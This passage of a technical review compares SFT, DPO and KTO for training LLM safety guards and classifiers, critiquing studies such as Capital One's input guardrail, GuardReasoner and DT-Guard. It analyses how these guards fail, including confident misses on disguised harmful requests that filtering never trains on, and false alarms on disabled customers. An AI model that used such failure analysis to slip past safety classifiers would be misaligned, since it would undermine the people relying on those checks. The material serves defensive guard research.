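Feng and Yang also trained with DPO alone, without any SFT. This reached an accuracy of 89.46%, which they suggest is because the preference signal closely resembles the supervised one. The loss printed in their paper has no reference model, which makes the resemblance even closer. With two labels, it becomes the −log σ(yβL) described earlier, where y = +1 now stands for a paraphrase and L for the log-odds of that label. Because the output layer has only two labels, SFT's penalty for probability on other tokens is zero, and the two losses differ only in β, which Feng and Yang set to 0.2. At the optimum, the printed loss makes the log-odds five times as large as SFT does, but L changes sign at the same point, so the verdicts are the same. The output layer could produce the whole change by multiplying its weights by five. If the code follows the printed formula,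 this experiment compares ordinary classification training at two scales.

They don't mention a reference model in their method section either, so they may have run the experiments without one. Omitting it probably makes little difference for DPO from the start, since a newly added output layer usually gives log-odds close to zero. It matters more for DPO after SFT, where a reference model would give every pair equal weight at the start. Without one, the second stage is close to continued SFT, so a gain of 0.18 points would be evidence about longer training rather than about DPO.

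### Patient triage

DPO appeared to help on another bare-label task in the clinical study. Savage and colleagues trained the models to triage patient messages from Stanford clinics, using 1,300 of 1,800 messages for training and 200 for testing. The two questions were whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply and whether the message was urgent. One physician supplied all the labels, and the rejected answer was again the opposite label.

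For the choice of responder, DPO raised F1 from 58 to 74 on Llama and from 58 to 66 on Mistral (the journal abstract gives Mistral's starting score as 52). For urgency, Llama's F1 rose from 79 to 91, while Mistral's fell from 87 to 85. Every change except Mistral's on urgency was significant at p < 0.001.

Savage, Ma and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to abstract criteria in the journal version of their study, *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine by Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025). They suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while DPO's contrast between right and wrong answers lets the model recognise more complex patterns. But the tasks also differ in how much SFT had achieved. It raised Llama's F1 from 63 to 98 on infections, added only 3 points on the choice of responder, and lowered the score on urgency.

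The preprint's supplementary figures suggest that part of the gain came from a shifted decision threshold. After SFT, Llama identified 34% of the messages that needed a physician and correctly left 99% of the others to an assistant. After DPO, the rates were 80% and 84%. Lowering the threshold for "physician" would also have raised the first rate and reduced the second. The measure d′, from signal detection theory, can separate a shifted threshold from better discrimination. It estimates how far apart the scores of the two classes lie, assuming that both follow bell curves of equal width. By this rough measure, Llama's discrimination barely changed (1.9 before DPO and 1.8 after), so a new threshold might have given it most of its improvement without further training. But Mistral's discrimination improved from 1.0 to 1.6.

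The urgency result is less clearly an improvement. Llama's F1 rose from 79 to 91, but the share of urgent messages it caught fell from 76% to 63%. A model with a recall of 63% can't have an F1 above 77 on urgent messages, so the reported 91 probably treats "non-urgent" as the positive class. Here d′ did rise, from 1.2 to 1.6, so DPO seems to have improved discrimination while shifting the decision boundary towards missing urgent messages, the more dangerous error. A safety classifier with the same change would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful content, such as bomb recipes.

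In Gupta and colleagues' study, DPO shifted the decision boundary towards flagging more cases, which was partly by design. Their pairs, which included structured reasoning, ranked a correct answer above a false alarm and a false alarm above a missed case. With 721 pairs, DPO reduced missed cases from 158 to 64 but doubled false alarms from 137 to 274. Macro-F1 fell from 77.95 to 76.37.

DPO doesn't help with every hard task. In a third classification task, which appears in the preprint but not the journal version, the models had to diagnose the cause of low blood sodium from three laboratory values in otherwise identical text. Llama scored 18 after SFT and 27 after DPO (p = 0.79), and Mistral scored 16 after each. If these are macro-F1 scores, a model that gave the same diagnosis every time would score about 17. Neither method seems to have taught the models to use the laboratory values.

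### Style and discrimination

Mahajan and Rangaswamy attribute their result to DPO's purpose, which they describe as optimising style and preference in generated text, not discriminating between classes. Little about the loss supports this, since with two labels it is a form of logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier. Feng and Yang's model learned the paraphrase task almost as well with DPO alone as with SFT.

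Their other experiment also counts against the explanation that DPO mainly helps with style. They trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as the chosen answer and the model's own continuation as the rejected one. DPO's best gain over SFT was 0.28 points on chrF, a measure of character overlap out of 100, while random sampling alone gave a standard deviation of about 0.28. This is weak evidence, because the datasets had between 65 and 325 preference pairs and chrF is a crude measure of style.

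A better explanation considers what the rejected answer adds. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) observes that open-ended writing rarely has one best answer, and that preference training helps most where people can tell better from worse but can't list the right answers. With two bare labels, the correct label determines the wrong one, so the pair contains no information beyond the correct label. This also weakens the clinical explanation, because SFT already lowers the wrong label's probability whenever it raises the correct label's.

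Savage and colleagues' free-text tasks fit this account. They removed the options from medical exam questions and used one of the wrong options as the rejected answer, so DPO supplied information that SFT had not. Accuracy rose from 28% to 36% on Llama and from 33% to 40% on Mistral. The same may apply to guards that learn from written reasoning, such as *DT-Guard* (2026), even though the finished guard gives its verdicts without reasoning. DPO on the model's own correct and incorrect answers raised DT-Guard's average F1 from 86.4 to 87.8.

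The effects may also be small because the same labels were repeated. In the infection and paraphrase studies, DPO reused examples that SFT had already fitted. The extreme speech study used new examples for DPO, so repetition can't explain its result. The labels may limit the score there, since Mahajan and Rangaswamy note that human annotators often disagree about these classes. Even a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini reached only 71.65.

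If DPO on bare labels achieves little more than extra SFT would, its training time also matters. In the clinical study, 1,000 training steps for text classification took about 20 minutes with SFT and 50 with DPO.

### Hateful memes and low-confidence pairs

The strongest contrary result comes from *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model for images and text, to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a meme is hateful. The chosen answer was the recorded label and the rejected one its opposite, as in the infection task. Unlike the infection study, it ran DPO only on memes for which the SFT model had low confidence, meaning that the probability of the more likely label fell below a threshold.

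On the Hateful Memes Challenge dataset, adding DPO to label-only SFT raised macro-F1 from 71.07 to 75.80 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 75.15 to 80.27 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The full method first uses Wikipedia to teach the model background knowledge about the memes. With this knowledge stage included, DPO added 4.2 points for the smaller model but only 1.7 for the larger, which had already reached 81.76 before DPO.

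The filter seems to be essential. Xu and colleagues' plain DPO baseline, which used the same kind of pairs, scored 0.8 to 1.8 points below label-only SFT in five of six comparisons across three datasets and two model sizes. They also found that using every training example in the final DPO stage often made results worse. The best confidence threshold was 0.8 for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger, whose confidence was above 0.9 on most training examples.

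DPO gives all pairs equal weight at the start of training, which is a reason to filter out examples that the model already classifies correctly. This filter removes most of them. It also selects mistakes that are easy to reverse. A confidence below 0.6 means that the log-odds favour the wrong label by at most 0.41, so a small margin is enough to change the verdict. But confident mistakes never enter the preference data. If a guard passes a disguised bomb request with 95% confidence, this procedure will not train it on that example, even when the dataset has the correct label.

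A gain of about 5 points on two model sizes is more persuasive than the one-point differences in the other studies, but it is less clear that DPO caused it. Extra training on difficult examples might have produced much of the gain with either the SFT or the DPO loss, and the published ablation has no run that continues SFT on the same low-confidence memes.

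## Capital One's input guardrail: pairs of written explanations

A pair of written explanations can contain more information than a pair of bare labels, because the explanation for the wrong verdict contains a specific mistake, such as taking a suspicious role-play request at face value. DPO can make that mistake less likely. In *Refining Input Guardrails*, Kazemi Rad, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) tried this at the US bank Capital One with four open models: Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B.

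### The guard and its training data

Capital One's guard reads a user's query and a policy against fraud, other malicious requests and jailbreaks. It writes an explanation, then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the query violates the policy. The chatbot uses both to decide how to reply, so the explanation matters as well as the verdict. The explanation has to be short because the user is waiting.

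The team used 400 training queries, half malicious and half safe, and about 6,800 test queries in the same proportion. The malicious ones came from public collections of harmful instructions and jailbreak prompts. Mixtral generated the safe ones.

Mixtral also drafted an answer to each training query, and the team corrected these drafts by hand to produce the accepted answers. For each query they then prepared three rejected answers, 1,200 in all, and checked by hand that each had the intended flaw. There were three kinds:

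- wrong reasoning that led to a wrong verdict
- partly correct reasoning with some errors, followed by either a right or a wrong verdict
- a long answer without the required fields for the explanation and the verdict.

They also reused bad answers from Mixtral's first drafts. In its summary of the work, Capital One stresses that each of a query's three rejected answers should have a different flaw. If every query had one of each kind, between 400 and 800 of the 1,200 pairs would contrast a correct verdict with a wrong one. The other pairs could teach only reasoning style, wording or format.

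### Two pairs worked through

One training query is a request for a short story about escaping the police in a high-speed chase. Mixtral drafted an explanation that writing such a story is not illegal, with the verdict "No". The team rejected this draft and wrote an accepted answer that treats the query as an implicit request for help with a crime, with the verdict "Yes". This pair teaches a debatable judgement, since many moderators would allow a car-chase story. A guard trained on it may start to flag ordinary crime fiction.

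Another query asks for a marketing campaign that exploits the fears of vulnerable people. Both answers end in "Yes", but the rejected one repeats the whole query. The accepted one omits this and names the part of the policy that the query violates.

The DPO margin shows what each pair teaches. Let e be an explanation and v the verdict after it, and let Δ be the change in log-probability since the reference model. The margin then has two parts:

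```
m  =  [ Δ log π(e_w|x)  −  Δ log π(e_l|x) ]
    + [ Δ log π(v_w|x, e_w)  −  Δ log π(v_l|x, e_l) ]
```

In the marketing pair, v_w and v_l are both "Yes". DPO therefore raises the probability of "Yes" after the concise explanation and lowers it after the wordy one, which doesn't help the guard distinguish safe queries from unsafe ones. This does little harm because the gradient from a token shrinks as its probability approaches one, and "Yes" is nearly certain after either explanation. Almost all of the training signal goes to the explanation, so the guard learns a style of explanation rather than how to judge queries.

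In the police-chase pair, too, each explanation makes its own verdict nearly certain, so the second bracket contributes little. But the two explanations lead to opposite verdicts, so the guard still learns the verdict through the reasoning that precedes it. When DPO makes the accepted explanation more likely than the rejected one, it also makes "Yes" more likely.

### SFT produced most of the gain

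Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared each original model with versions trained by SFT on the accepted answers, by SFT followed by DPO, and by SFT followed by KTO, which needs no pairs. They measured F1, the attack detection ratio (their name for recall), the false positive rate and the share of answers in an invalid format.

SFT gave by far the largest improvement on all four models, except in false positives. None of the original models reached an F1 of 80. DPO and KTO improved on SFT only marginally, and KTO was slightly ahead of DPO on every model except Llama 3 8B. A detection rate of 93% on 3,400 malicious queries has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, and the study reports no repeated training runs, so small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better. The choice of model could matter more than the extra training stage, since Mixtral after SFT and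 KTO scored slightly below Mistral 7B after SFT alone.

The best guard was Llama 3 8B trained with SFT and DPO. Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared it with three public models. For two of them, ProtectAI's DeBERTaV3 and Meta's PromptGuard, the comparison used only jailbreaks and safe queries.

| Test queries | Model | F1 | Detection (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Llama 3 8B, SFT and DPO | 96.1 | 93.3 | 0.8 |
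| All | LlamaGuard-2 | 69.2 | 54.2 | 2.2 |
| Jailbreaks and safe | Llama 3 8B, SFT and DPO | 96.1 | 93.2 | 0.8 |
| Jailbreaks and safe | DeBERTaV3 | 81.4 | 71.2 | 3.3 |
| Jailbreaks and safe | PromptGuard | 63.8 | 98.2 | 99.8 |

The paper reports a 172% advantage over LlamaGuard-2 in detection, but 172% is the ratio of 93.3 to 54.2, so the new guard detected 72% more attacks. The comparison also favours Capital One's guard because it had trained on queries from the same collections as the test, while LlamaGuard-2 had only a custom description of the policy in its prompt.

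Every training method also made Llama 3 8B follow the output format more reliably. Its share of invalid answers fell from 16.8% in the original model to 0.3% after SFT and DPO. Some of the original model's invalid answers were refusals, such as declining to help with a query about making a suicide vest instead of classifying it. The model had evidently detected the danger, so part of the gain from training may come from better formatting rather than better classification.

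False positives rose, and for Llama 3 8B the rate went from 0.1% in the original model to 1.6% after SFT and KTO, or from about 3 to about 54 of the 3,400 safe queries. When a user with Parkinson's disease had trouble typing account details and asked for a workaround, the KTO guard treated the request as an attempt to bypass security. It also flagged a question about changing a username and a complaint that the chatbot had run out of jokes. Kazemi Rad and colleagues suggest that the Parkinson's query may resemble jailbreaks that use a persona or a pretext. They consider missed attacks more serious than false alarms, but a bank could still harm disabled customers by treating them as attackers.

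### An easy test

The team wanted the safe queries to be harmless, everyday requests that clearly differed from the attacks. This makes the test much easier than moderation near the boundary, where a safe query may mention a crime or share most of its words with a dangerous one. A guard could score well by distinguishing Mixtral's tidy questions from jailbreak prompts collected on Reddit and Discord. A false positive rate of 0.8% on such queries is therefore weak evidence of the rate on safe queries near the boundary, such as a novelist's questions about poison.

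Also, half of the test queries were malicious. If one query in a hundred were an attack, the same error rates would produce about 79 false alarms for every 93 attacks caught.

A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. One test query combines a garbled passage about "cyberchess" with a question about creating a fake persona to manipulate someone. The KTO guard correctly output "Yes", but its explanation was that the user was asking for help with self-harm or suicide. This counts as a success in the detection score, but a chatbot that relied on the explanation might respond to the wrong problem.

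Kazemi Rad and colleagues suspect that DPO and KTO added little because each query needed more rejected answers, or more varied ones. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number or the mix. An easy test also leaves less room for improvement after SFT. Many rejected answers may also have contained mistakes that the guard no longer made, since SFT had already taught it the format. The published examples of rejected answers came from Mixtral, so they may not reflect the errors of the other three models. DT-Guard's developers avoided this mismatch by sampling answers from the guard itself.

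### KTO: good and bad marks without pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a mark of "good" or "bad" for each answer. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make choices under risk. In that theory people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. KTO applies this to changes in an answer's probability:

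```
r  =  log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

good answer:   loss  =  λ_D · ( 1 − σ( β · (r − z0) ) )
bad answer:    loss  =  λ_U · ( 1 − σ( β · (z0 − r) ) )
```

Here r is the change in the answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, and z0 is the reference point. The weights λ_D and λ_U, for desirable and undesirable answers, are both 1 by default. Training lowers the loss by moving r above z0 for desirable answers and below it for undesirable ones.

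In theory, z0 is the average r over answers the current model would write, which is the KL divergence term in the RLHF objective. Sampling those answers is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z0 by pairing inputs with answers to other inputs in the same training batch. For a guard, this might mean measuring how much training has raised the probability of the cake prompt's explanation when the input is the bomb prompt. They average these values, set the average to zero if it is negative, and do not pass gradients through the result.

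This prevents changes unrelated to the input from lowering the loss. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of a good explanation by 20. If z0 is zero, the loss has fallen from 0.50 to 0.12. But if training has also raised the log-probability of mismatched explanations by 20 on average, perhaps because the model now opens every answer with the same phrase, then z0 is 20 and the loss is back at 0.50. To lower the loss, the model has to learn what makes an explanation right for a particular query.

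In Capital One's setup, z0 probably mattered little. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that their estimate of z0 quickly approaches zero when KTO follows SFT on the same good answers, and they suggest setting it to zero in that case. However, *Safe at the Margins* (2025) describes unstable rewards and gradients when training a chat model with KTO and attributes them to z0.

KTO also treats outliers differently from DPO. Its push is strongest when r equals z0 and falls towards zero in both directions. With β at 0.1, an answer that has moved 50 log units the wrong way gets less than 3% of the maximum push, while DPO would push a pair with a margin of −50 at almost full strength. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this protects KTO from mislabelled data but can make it ignore examples that are correct but difficult. They expect DPO to do better when preferences have little noise and few contradictions.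 Hand-checked explanations should come closer to that than most public preference data, although the police-chase label shows that checking does not remove every dispute.

On general chat and reasoning tasks, KTO matched or exceeded DPO for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment, KTO still outperformed DPO when Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good answers. This flexibility could suit a guard in use, because a reviewer who sees a false alarm can mark the answer "bad" without writing a better explanation. Capital One's study did not test this advantage, because every training query already had both accepted and rejected answers. KTO was also slower in that study, taking about 14 GPU-hours on top of SFT for Llama 3 8B, compared with 3 for DPO.

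A guard dataset with only correct labels is still not enough. Suppose the SFT model already gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 on the bomb prompt. Raising that to 1 increases the log-probability by only 0.105, so with β at 0.1 and z0 at zero, the KTO loss falls from 0.500 to 0.497. Lowering the probability of "safe" from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the loss on that bad answer from 0.50 to 0.39. Most of the training signal after SFT would therefore come from the bad answers, which the developer has to supply.

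Ethayarajh and colleagues also recommend adjusting the weights for the numbers of good and bad answers, so that the good answers have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With Capital One's 400 accepted and 1,200 rejected answers, λ_D would be between 3 and 4.5 if λ_U stayed at 1. Kazemi Rad and colleagues do not list these weights among the settings they searched. At the default values, the rejected answers would have had three times the total weight of the accepted ones.

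Raising λ_U penalises both kinds of guard error more heavily, because passing the bomb prompt and flagging the cake prompt are both bad answers. Penalising missed attacks more than false alarms requires giving the unsafe inputs more weight, as with DPO. *GuardPaint* (2026) gives KTO's loss aversion as a reason for choosing it when missing harmful material is worse than blocking something harmless, but it deals with image generation, where a bad answer is a harmful image.

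### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive a closer link between good/bad marks and DPO. Let a be β times r for a good answer, and b the same quantity for a bad one. DPO's loss on the pair is always below the sum of two separate classification losses:

```
− log σ(a − b)   <   − log σ(a)  −  log σ(−b)
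```

Reducing the sum therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, and each term needs only one of the two answers. At the start of training, when a and b are zero, the DPO loss is 0.69 and the sum is 1.39. To narrow this gap, Jung and colleagues subtract the same offset from both rewards. The offset is the midpoint between the average reward of the good answers and that of the bad ones.

The inequality assumes that good and bad answers come from the same mix of inputs. User feedback often breaks this assumption, so the method trains a small classifier to estimate how likely each input is to come with a good mark rather than a bad one. It then multiplies the loss on each bad answer by the ratio of these two probabilities. This could backfire for a guard. If 90% of the marks on one kind of jailbreak are bad, the ratio is only 1 to 9, so the method gives little weight to errors on the inputs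 where the guard fails most often.

In a test of chat quality, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with the plain classification loss won 12.2% of comparisons against GPT-3.5. Adding both the offset and the reweighting raised this to 16.2%. Ethayarajh and colleagues had found that replacing KTO's σ with log σ, which this method's loss uses, lowered accuracy on maths problems from 53.5% to 42.5%. The two studies used different data and tests, and neither involved training a guard model.

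### A later comparison on hate speech

Nghiem, a joint first author of the Capital One study, later compared DPO and KTO in *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025), which trained models to classify social media posts and explain the label. One dataset, HateXplain, has the classes "hate", "offensive" and "normal". For each post, the model wrote an explanation for the correct label and one for every wrong label. Unlike many of Capital One's pairs, every DPO pair therefore contained one explanation for the correct label and one for a wrong label.

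With 256 training posts per class, DPO raised the macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 8B on HateXplain from 58 after SFT to 64. KTO had no useful effect on this dataset and lowered the score on two other hate-speech tasks. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that DPO's direct contrast helps the model distinguish labels with similar meanings, while KTO's separate good and bad marks give too weak a signal.

The difference may also come from the balance of the data. With six labels, as in one of the tasks, KTO trains on five bad explanations for each good one, so the bad ones dominate unless the developer adjusts the weights. DPO uses the good explanation in all five pairs, which balances the two sides automatically. DPO may also have gained more here than at Capital One simply because an F1 of 58 leaves far more room for improvement.

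More labelled data could still help more than explanation pairs. A Llama model trained by SFT on every available label, without explanations, scored 72 on HateXplain, against 64 for the DPO model trained on 6% of the data. It also scored higher on the six-label task (67 to 60), but lower on the third task (62 to 69).

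## GuardReasoner and DT-Guard: pairs sampled from the model's own verdicts

Capital One's rejected answers may not have reflected the guard's own errors. If a developer instead samples several answers to the same input from the guard, any wrong verdicts are errors it actually makes, and any correct ones show that it can also get the input right. Two teams built preference pairs this way for guards trained on written reasoning.

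To measure a reasoning guard's confidence, a developer also has to sample whole answers, called rollouts, and count how many are correct. Xu and colleagues could read their model's confidence from the probability of its label, but a reasoning guard's verdict depends on the reasoning it happens to write first. All F1 scores below are out of 100.

### How GuardReasoner's pairs are built

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guards with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from Meta's Llama models. Each guard judges in a single answer whether the user's prompt is harmful, whether the chat model's reply is harmful, and whether the reply refuses the request.

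The training data came from four public safety datasets, which have labels but no reasoning. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each prompt, the reply and the correct labels, and asked it to write the steps that lead to those labels. This produced about 127,000 examples with an average of 3.6 reasoning steps each. Just over two thirds came from WildGuard's training set. Three passes of SFT on these examples taught the Llama models to reason before giving their verdicts.

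The SFT model then generated several rollouts for each training input, at a temperature of 1.0 so that less likely answers would also appear. Liu and colleagues kept only the hard examples, those with both correct and incorrect rollouts. For each example, they picked a correct rollout at random as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer.

Suppose a user asks for a bomb recipe as part of a film script. In one rollout, the guard reasons that the recipe would also work outside the film and labels the prompt harmful. In another, it treats the request as creative writing and labels the prompt unharmful. These rollouts form a preference pair that targets the guard's inconsistency on fictional requests, with the first rollout as the chosen answer. Because the selection checks only the verdicts, a rollout that reaches "harmful" through bad reasoning can also become the chosen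 answer. This may happen often, since there are only two possible labels.

Each pair's loss has a weight α that depends on the numbers of incorrect and correct rollouts:

```
α  =  1 + Norm( k_incorrect − k_correct, γ )          γ = 0.2
```

Norm rescales the difference to between −γ and γ, so the weights run from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the guard is wrong in seven of eight rollouts on one input and one of eight on another, and these are the extremes in the dataset. The harder input then counts 1.5 times as much as the easier one. SFT on bare labels would weight them by about seven to one, because its gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong label. The weighting is mild by comparison, and the ablation doesn't show whether it helped because it has no run with equal weights.

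Liu and colleagues also trained three extra models, each on WildGuard's data and two of the other three datasets, and added pairs from these models' rollouts to the existing ones. This brought the total to 23,000 pairs for the 1B guard, 14,000 for the 3B and 15,000 for the 8B. The purpose was diversity, but the extra models may also help because a model may memorise the labels of its training inputs after three passes over the data. Each extra model was trained without one of the datasets, so its mistakes on that dataset may be closer to those a guard makes on new text.

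DPO training made two passes over the pairs, with β set to 0.01, a tenth of Rafailov and colleagues' default, and an SFT loss added to prevent collapse. With β this small, the DPO loss does little to limit how far the model moves from the reference model, but the 8B guard's DPO stage lasted only about 117 steps of 256 pairs each.

### How much DPO added

Liu and colleagues tested each stage on 13 benchmarks and averaged F1 over the three tasks.

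| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare labels, WildGuard data only | 74.32 | 73.61 | 78.89 |
| Bare labels, all four datasets | 74.71 | 72.74 | 67.48 |
| SFT with reasoning | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| SFT, then DPO on the model's own pairs | 81.53 | 82.15 | 83.59 |
| SFT, then DPO on pairs from all models | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

SFT with reasoning produced most of the improvement, although the size of that gain depends heavily on the baseline. On the same four datasets, the 8B model gained almost 16 points from reasoning. But the baseline without reasoning had an F1 of 56.57 on refusals, compared with 87.65 for the model trained on WildGuard alone, so something other than the lack of reasoning may have lowered its score. WildGuard, a 7B guard that gives labels without reasoning, averaged 81.96 on the same benchmarks, 1.4 points below the 8B model after reasoning SFT. That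 gap is closer to the gain of about one point that Sreedhar and colleagues found when they compared training with and without reasoning on the same data.

DPO on pairs from all the models raised the average score by 0.97 points for the 1B guard, 0.67 for the 3B and 0.70 for the 8B. The 1B guard got no better overall at detecting harm, because its F1 fell from 78.57 to 77.18 on prompts and rose from 78.46 to 79.78 on replies. Its average rose only because refusal detection improved from 85.99 to 88.97, mostly on one benchmark with 499 items. Since each answer contains several verdicts, some rollouts may have counted as incorrect only because their refusal verdict was wrong, and training on pairs built from those would do little to improve harm detection. The two larger guards improved on both harm tasks. The 8B model's F1 rose from 80.35 to 81.09 on prompts and from 80.03 to 80.97 on replies.

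These gains are small enough for training noise to matter, and the ablation has only one run per setting. The paper's main results give slightly different scores for what should be the same final models. For example, the 1B guard scores 79.06 on replies there and 79.78 in the ablation. For comparison, Sreedhar and colleagues trained a guard on four different random samples of 5,000 examples and found a standard deviation of 0.5 points in average F1. The three DPO gains are between 1.3 and 2 times that. Some benefit from DPO seems likely because all three model sizes improved, but its size is uncertain.

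Pairs from the extra models added about 0.45 points at every size, which was roughly half of the 1B guard's gain and two thirds of the others'. Because those runs also had more pairs to train on, the comparison can't show whether variety or quantity helped.

### DT-Guard sorts examples into three groups

GuardReasoner discards inputs on which every rollout is wrong, because there is no correct rollout to choose. In *DT-Guard* (July 2026), a team at Ant Group trains on those inputs in another way. Its guard is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that labels the user's intent, then the risk category, then the safety level.

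After a first stage of SFT, the guard generates three rollouts for each training example, and the number of correct verdicts determines what happens next:

- With three correct, the example is skipped.
- With none correct, the example goes into another round of SFT, with written reasoning that leads to the recorded label.
- With one or two correct, the correct and incorrect rollouts become preference pairs for DPO.

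An example with one correct rollout and two different incorrect ones can produce two pairs. It then counts twice as much as an example with a single incorrect rollout, which emphasises difficulty more than GuardReasoner's weights do.

Average F1 over prompts and replies was 86.0 after the first stage, 86.4 after the extra SFT and 87.8 after DPO. Most of the DPO gain was on prompts, where F1 rose from 86.5 to 88.6. On replies it rose from 86.3 to 87.0. Four of the ten prompt benchmarks show how the stages interacted:

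| Prompt benchmark | First SFT | After extra SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 93.6 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| ToxicChat | 72.3 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
| S-Eval | 84.2 | 90.1 | 94.3 |
| Sorry-Bench | 70.2 | 81.8 | 84.6 |

The extra SFT raised two of these scores sharply and lowered the other two, XSTest and ToxicChat. XSTest includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, so the guard had probably started to flag more prompts of every kind. DPO then recovered most of the loss on XSTest and about half of the loss on ToxicChat. These two benchmarks account for nearly half of DPO's gain on prompts, so some of that gain only reversed losses from the extra SFT. DPO might have added less if it had directly followed the first SFT stage, but the Ant Group team did not report that combination.

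In the same table, DPO raised all four scores and lowered F1 on only one of the ten prompt benchmarks, OpenAI's moderation set, by less than a point. This is the best sign that DPO improved the guard's judgement, because a shifted decision threshold usually helps on some benchmarks and hurts on others, as the extra SFT did. As with GuardReasoner, there is one score per stage and no estimate of the variation between training runs.

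### What three rollouts can measure

If a guard reaches the correct verdict with probability p on a given input, three independent rollouts are mixed with probability

```
1 − p³ − (1 − p)³   =   3p(1 − p)
```

| Chance of a correct rollout | All three correct | Mixed | None correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 27% | 73% |
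| 0.01 | under 0.1% | 3% | 97% |

The rule is most likely to select inputs near p = 0.5, but easier inputs can still make up most of the dataset because there are many more of them. Suppose 9,000 inputs have p = 0.95 and 1,000 have p = 0.5. About 1,280 of the easier inputs will produce mixed rollouts, compared with 750 of the harder ones, so most of the "hard examples" will be inputs that the guard gets right 95% of the time.

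Taking more rollouts makes this worse if a single error makes an input count as hard. With 16 rollouts, about 5,000 of the 9,000 easier inputs would qualify. But a developer would also have a much better estimate of p for each input, and could keep only inputs where, say, a quarter to three quarters of the rollouts are correct.

How much DPO can help on an input with p = 0.9 depends on how the guard generates its reasoning. If the guard samples its reasoning, one verdict in ten is wrong, and DPO can reduce this. If it always follows the most likely reasoning, the verdict is probably already right, and there is less to gain. Inputs with p slightly below 0.5 offer more, because a small increase in p can reverse the usual verdict.

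### Confident errors and wrong labels

Selecting inputs on which the guard's verdicts are inconsistent misses confident errors, as Xu and colleagues' confidence filter does. If a guard is wrong in 99% of rollouts on an input, all three sampled rollouts will be wrong about 97% of the time, and the input will then yield no preference pair. GuardReasoner's extra models might still produce a pair if one of them sometimes gives the correct verdict. In DT-Guard, the input would go to the extra SFT stage.

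The same rule tends to select mislabelled inputs. Suppose a dataset labels a harmless prompt as harmful, and the guard judges it harmless 90% of the time. Only 10% of the rollouts then count as correct, so a set of three includes both correct and incorrect rollouts 27% of the time. In those cases, DPO would train the guard to prefer a rollout that argued for the wrong label over one that was right. GuardReasoner's weighting makes this worse, because it gives a weight above 1 to inputs whose rollouts are mostly marked incorrect.

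Selecting only inputs with mixed rollouts concentrates label errors. Suppose 3% of 10,000 inputs are mislabelled, and the guard agrees with the label 97% of the time when the label is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. With three rollouts per input, the verdicts will be mixed on about 850 correctly labelled inputs and 80 mislabelled ones. Wrong labels then make up about 9% of the DPO examples, compared with 3% of the original data.

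DT-Guard's extra SFT stage is even more vulnerable to wrong labels. In the same example, 73% of the mislabelled inputs would have no rollouts counted as correct, and the guard would train on them again with reasoning that defends the wrong label. The Ant Group team therefore checked its labels before training by having another language model, GLM-5.1, label all 1.9 million raw examples. The team kept examples where the new label matched the original. When the labels differed, GLM-5.1 judged the example three more times. If the three verdicts agreed, human experts checked the correction, and if they were split, the team relabelled the example "borderline". About 58% of the raw data remained. This process should remove many careless labels, but not mistakes that GLM-5.1 shares with the original annotators.

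Sreedhar and colleagues tried to avoid label errors by defining difficulty more narrowly. They took four rollouts for each example and treated it as difficult if two or three were correct. If a guard agrees with a wrong label 10% of the time, this rule admits the example about 5% of the time, while a rule that accepts any mixture of correct and incorrect rollouts admits it 34% of the time. The narrower rule also excludes correctly labelled inputs that the guard usually gets wrong, which are often the ones where training could help most.

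Liu and colleagues have some evidence of how common wrong labels are in the benchmarks, though not in the training data. They sampled cases in which GuardReasoner disagreed with the benchmark's label and had three annotators relabel them. The annotators, who had master's degrees in technical subjects, saw the guard's verdict and explanation. They agreed with each other 93.8% of the time, and a majority vote settled the rest. With the corrected labels, the 8B guard's average F1 rose from 84.09 to 90.98. Its F1 on prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92, which implies that the annotators sided with the guard on nearly half of its apparent errors.

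The corrected score is probably too generous. The annotators reviewed only cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the label, so they could not find wrong labels that it agreed with. Its fluent explanations may also have persuaded them on borderline cases. The corrections raised Llama Guard 3's F1 on prompts much less, from 68.47 to 69.37. Still, if only a fifth of GuardReasoner's 6.9-point rise reflects real label errors, that fifth is twice the gain from DPO. The four training sets come from the same collections as several of the benchmarks, so they probably contain similar errors. The guard's explanations could be used to relabel the hard examples before DPO, but Liu and colleagues corrected only the test labels.

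### Learning from reasoning that the guard will not write

DT-Guard's preference pairs contain reasoning, but the deployed guard outputs only its three labels, which saves time. The 8B GuardReasoner outputs about 260 tokens per item and takes 36 milliseconds, while a model of the same size trained on labels alone outputs 17 tokens and takes 14 milliseconds.

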